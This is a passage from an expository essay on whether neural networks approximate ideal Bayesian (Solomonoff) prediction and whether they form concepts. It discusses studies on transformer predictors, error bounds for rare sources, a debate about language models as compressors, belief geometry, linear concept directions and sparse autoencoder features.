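The first result is the clearest, because the ideal predictor is known exactly. On a sample sequence, the large transformer's predictions almost matched those of context tree weighting. The third result is harder to interpret, because nobody can compute the ideal loss for random programs. To bound it, Grau-Moya and colleagues took the program behind each sequence, removed its useless instructions and calculated its probability. If that probability is $2^{-80}$, the ideal predictor loses at most 80 bits on the whole sequence,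 while assigning equal probability to the 17 possible symbols loses about 1,046 bits.

Beating this limit is an achievement, since the networks were never given the programs. But Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the limit as loose. Many other programs may print the same sequence, and each one that does adds to the probability the ideal predictor assigns to it. A network could therefore beat the limit and still be far from ideal.

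Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on the fifteen tasks, which they had never seen. But on sequences four times as long as those in training, transformers failed even on the tree sources, while LSTMs performed much better. This suggests that the transformers had not learned the general method, which should work at any length.

A network also has to save computation. To copy the time-limited mixture directly, it would have to be wide enough to run many programs in parallel and have as many layers as the programs have steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that it could have fewer layers if the programs share patterns of computation that the network can reuse. Saving computation is therefore a reason for a network to form reusable parts, and this reason doesn't apply to an ideal predictor. The experiment didn't look for such parts, though. Even with reuse,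 no fast network can come close to ideal prediction on all of these sources if cryptography is secure.

### Accurate on average, unreliable in rare cases

Real networks never reach the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this matters. Let $\eta$ be the number of bits by which a network's average loss on a whole sequence exceeds the minimum, and let $w$ be the weight of a particular source in the training mixture. Then the network's total squared error on that source is at most about

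$$1.1\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 bits. The limit is then about 6 for a source with a weight of 1/32 and nearly 12 million for a source with a weight of $2^{-30}$. The ideal predictor's total error on the second source is at most about 21.

Li and Teng prove that errors of this size are possible. Suppose a source begins with a passage that appears in only one training sequence out of $2^{30}$. A network could recognise that passage and then guess at random for the next ten million bits. This would add at most ten million bits to the loss on that sequence, but only about 0.01 bits to the average loss. The fault would be hard to detect during training, yet the network would be useless for predicting that source. For the universal prior, there are infinitely many sources on which errors can grow this quickly with the source's complexity.

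The extra error, averaged over sources in their training proportions, is at most a small multiple of $\eta$. A network can therefore do well on broad tests and still fail badly on something rare. Li and Teng suggest that developers can reduce this risk by adding artificial examples of rare tasks. In the case above, raising the source's weight from $2^{-30}$ to $2^{-10}$ reduces the $\eta/w$ term from over ten million to about ten. The theorem only shows what a small average error permits, and real networks' mistakes may be much less concentrated.

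### The dispute about language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, not from random programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) nevertheless presents both forms of the claim as theorems. It starts from the fact that any predictor can serve as a compressor. If a model gives a text a probability of $2^{-2000}$, arithmetic coding can store the text in about 2,000 bits, and the same model can decode it. The code and a decoder together form a program that prints the text.

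Wan and Mei add up the weights of all such programs. The total can't exceed the universal prior $M(x)$, which includes every program, and it rises as the model's loss falls. They conclude that training approximates the universal prior. They also show that predictions based on this restricted total are almost the same as the model's own.

The proof's weak point is inferring that the approximation approaches its target because it rises. Suppose a model treats the digits of pi as random. Its code for a million digits has about 3.3 million bits, while an ordinary program that calculates them might have a few thousand. Improving the model's predictions of newspaper articles does not narrow that gap. The proof also builds the model's weights into the universal machine, so they add nothing to the length of a program, which is a very large allowance for a model with billions of weights.

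Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept that Wan and Mei's total is part of the universal prior. But they object that training to predict the next token rewards a model only for matching the source of its data, which doesn't require weights of $2^{-L}$. This is compatible with Grau-Moya and colleagues' results, because there the random programs supplied those weights, whereas a language model's data reflect what people choose to write.

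Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights. They asked each model to continue sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared it with a mixture of 177,591 simple programs that print constants, repeating patterns or sequences in which each digit depends on the previous one or two. They also used a counting rule much like the one in context tree weighting, which does not favor simple programs. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 1/10 can never trail it by more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits.

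Every model exceeded that limit on its worst 24-digit sequence. The best model trailed the counting rule by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. On longer sequences, the three models closest to the limit leveled off at 7 to 13 bits behind the counting rule, while three others kept falling further behind up to 256 digits.

These results count against language models being close to this particular mixture, but they are weaker evidence about Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's mixture also contains the counting rule, with a weight that depends on the length of a program for the rule. If that program is 100 bits long, Solomonoff's mixture could itself trail the rule by up to about 100 bits. A gap that grew without limit would rule out any mixture containing the rule, but 256 digits may be too few to distinguish a growing gap from a large constant one.

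Zenil and colleagues also found that most of the models couldn't be any mixture of the 177,591 programs, because they predicted continuations that none of those programs produce. They acknowledge that this would be true of any model, including Solomonoff induction, that isn't confined to those programs. The format of the digits also affected some results. In one family of models, larger models seemed to behave more like the program mixture, but most of that trend disappeared when a space followed each digit. The researchers found no reliable effect of model size.

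In another of their experiments, context tree weighting predicted the next bit substantially better than a small transformer did, but it was no better at extending patterns beyond the range of the data or at recovering the program that generated the data. So even if a network's scores convincingly matched an ideal predictor's, we still wouldn't know what the network had learned.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

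We can examine a network's internal workings by recording its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes an input. Activations are easiest to interpret when we know what an ideal predictor would need to track.

Suppose a source has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it prints the letter that matches its state 80% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. It then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. An ideal predictor starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After seeing the letter a, and allowing for the possible move, it gives A a probability of 0.73 and the others 0.135 each. If the next letter is b, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of A, B and C to about 0.38, 0.56 and 0.07.

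Since the three probabilities add up to one, we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B or C. Each new letter moves the point. There are three possible points after one letter, nine after two and up to 59,049 after ten. For some sources, the full set of points forms a figure that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues found figures of this kind in transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. A single linear map, which multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds the results, converted the activations into the ideal belief for the history so far. This is much more direct evidence for the second form of the claim than a test score, because the network appears to calculate the quantity that Bayesian prediction requires.

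A belief can also contain information that the next prediction doesn't use. Suppose a source repeatedly prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. A transformer could look up the first bit again when predicting the third instead of storing it in the meantime, so good prediction alone doesn't guarantee that the belief appears in its activations at every step.

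In the earlier coin example, one program stored a probability curve for the coin's bias and another stored only two counts. Shai and colleagues' networks are more like the first, because their activations contain a belief about something hidden in a form that is easy to read. However, these sources are small and artificial, and their states are known in advance. A belief about the state of the entire source is also closer to a complete summary of the past than to a separate concept.

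A network has a stronger reason to represent parts of a source separately when they are independent. If ten processes like the one above run side by side, their joint state has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible values, so describing an arbitrary belief about it takes 59,048 independent numbers. If each process prints its own letter, the ten beliefs stay independent, and a network can store them separately in 20 numbers without losing information. If the processes affect one another, storing the beliefs separately may lose useful information, but it may still be the best use of limited space.

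### Concepts as directions

Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to directions in a language model's activations. For example, if we represent each word as a list of numbers, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Moving in that direction changes a word's gender but leaves other features, such as royalty, mostly unchanged.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain why this might happen. In their mathematical model, each word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or male. The context determines some of these and leaves the rest uncertain. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

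Jiang and colleagues prove that training on such data tends to give each concept a consistent direction. If the context shows that the ruler is a woman, the network should give "king" almost no chance, but its formula uses exponentials, so the probability can't be exactly zero. To make "queen" a million times as likely as "king", the network must score "queen" about 14 higher, and to make it a trillion times as likely, about 28 higher. Training therefore keeps pushing the two words apart, and in a simplified version of the problem, the push eventually has the same direction for every pair of words that differ only in gender. Independent concepts also tend to get directions nearly at right angles, so changing one has little effect on another.

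Simulations confirmed that these directions appear, and some of the model's predictions also held for LLaMA-2, a real language model. But Jiang and colleagues built the concepts into the data. Unless they state otherwise, their proofs also assume that every combination of concepts occurs in training, so twenty concepts would require more than a million different words. Their work explains how a network represents concepts when its data have this form, but doesn't show that any efficient predictor must divide the world into concepts.

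Finding a direction also doesn't prove that the network uses it as a separate part. Suppose a weather-forecasting network stores two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and uses $x$ to predict rain and $y$ to predict wind. A researcher may discover that $x + y$ measures very well how stormy it is. The researcher can easily calculate this sum from the activations, even though the network never does.

Changing the activations is a better test, though it can mislead too. If the researcher increases both numbers, the network predicts more rain and more wind, just as it would if it had a storm variable. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can change the numbers while keeping their sum, the measure of storminess, at 8, for example by going from $x = 2$ and $y = 6$ to $x = 6$ and $y = 2$. If the network based its forecasts on the sum, they would stay the same, but here it predicts more rain and less wind,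 so the sum is not a concept in the sense used here.

### Features that data alone can't settle

Researchers usually want to discover a network's concepts without guessing them in advance. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each set of activations using only a few features from a long learned list. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each feature and try to name it. An earlier informal test of condensation on GPT-2 used such features.

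Features are hard to identify because different lists of them can explain the same activations. Suppose two independent quantities $u$ and $v$ both follow the same bell curve around zero. Their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, are also independent and follow the same curve. Nobody could tell from the activations alone which pair the network "really" contains. Such a problem is unidentifiable, meaning even unlimited data would not single out one answer.

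Assuming that few features are active at once can help identify them. If $u$ and $v$ are never both nonzero, the activations lie along two lines whose directions reveal the features. But the same assumption can merge concepts. Suppose a network represents red things as (1, 0), squares as (0, 1) and red squares as (1, 1). Two features are enough, but a red square activates both. An autoencoder with room for a third feature can store "red square" separately, so that it never needs more than one at a time. This is an improvement by the autoencoder's standard of using few features at once, though the network may have no separate part for red squares.

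*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires, 2026) treats concept extraction as identifying the process that generated the data. Its general theorem reduces the question of whether a method can recover the right concepts to finding the intersection of two sets, and Squires applies it to several widely used methods. Recovering the right concepts matters in practice because people use extracted features to change a model's behaviour or remove something it has learned, and using a merged or mixed feature could change more than they intended.

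When features are unidentifiable, a list of named features isn't sufficient evidence that a network has concepts, though this doesn't show that it lacks them. In the example with $u$ and $v$, later layers might use $u$ for one set of predictions and $v$ for another, which would favour $u$ and $v$ over their sum and difference. Researchers can discover this by studying the network's later calculations, but not from the distribution of its activations.

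### Whether different learners should share abstractions

Supporters of the theory of natural latents have proposed a tool for finding a learner's concepts, called a pragmascope after the Greek word for a thing. It would take a trained network, perhaps along with its environment, and return the summaries that the network uses. If the theory is right, the tool should return matching summaries for two very different networks trained in the same environment. Its proponents compare it to a thermometer, which is useful only because temperature predicts which way heat will flow between almost any two objects.

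A critic objected that nobody had proved that abstraction is essential to learning. The critic wanted a proof that hypotheses built from layers of abstractions could be learned from little data, but not if any important part of the theory were left out. A defender replied that this was the wrong test, and that what matters is whether a wide variety of learners come to use the same abstractions, which the tool could help to check. Something can be easy to learn even if few learners would use it, and many learners might settle on some of these hypotheses even if the class as a whole were hard to learn.

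The critic then raised a serious difficulty by asking what this would mean for particular learners, such as AIXI or one that considers every environment with a small number of states. The second learner's designers chose its states, so finding those states inside it would show little about abstraction. With AIXI, the tool would face the problem described earlier, because an observer can find concepts in a mixture's predictions even if no part of the mixture corresponds to them.

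The theory might apply to gases. An observer who knew the exact position and speed of every molecule, and could simulate them all, would not need the concept of energy. Any observer with much less information or computing power, however intelligent, has to predict from quantities such as the total energy. Learners with very different designs could therefore share this abstraction because they all have limits. The argument is persuasive for gases, where small uncertainties quickly grow until the motions of individual molecules are unpredictable, but it doesn't show that different learners would also share concepts such as haircuts or dogs.

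If two language models formed matching concepts, the match might reflect human habits of description more than the structure of the world. Both models learn from text by people who had already divided the world into dogs, storms and kings, and both do better if they can predict how people use those words. A stronger test of whether concepts reflect the world would compare learners trained on data from different instruments, with no human labels.

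Experiments so far give reason to expect concept-like parts in fast predictors. Small transformers can track hidden states in a readable form, and training can give a concept a consistent direction when the data contain it. But such parts aren't always necessary. Context tree weighting predicted Grau-Moya and colleagues' tree sources as well as the best networks did, and those sources depend on at most the last 24 bits, so a table indexed by recent bits suits them. It is much harder to determine whether any fast method could predict language or images equally well without reusable parts, and finding such parts in a network doesn't answer that question.
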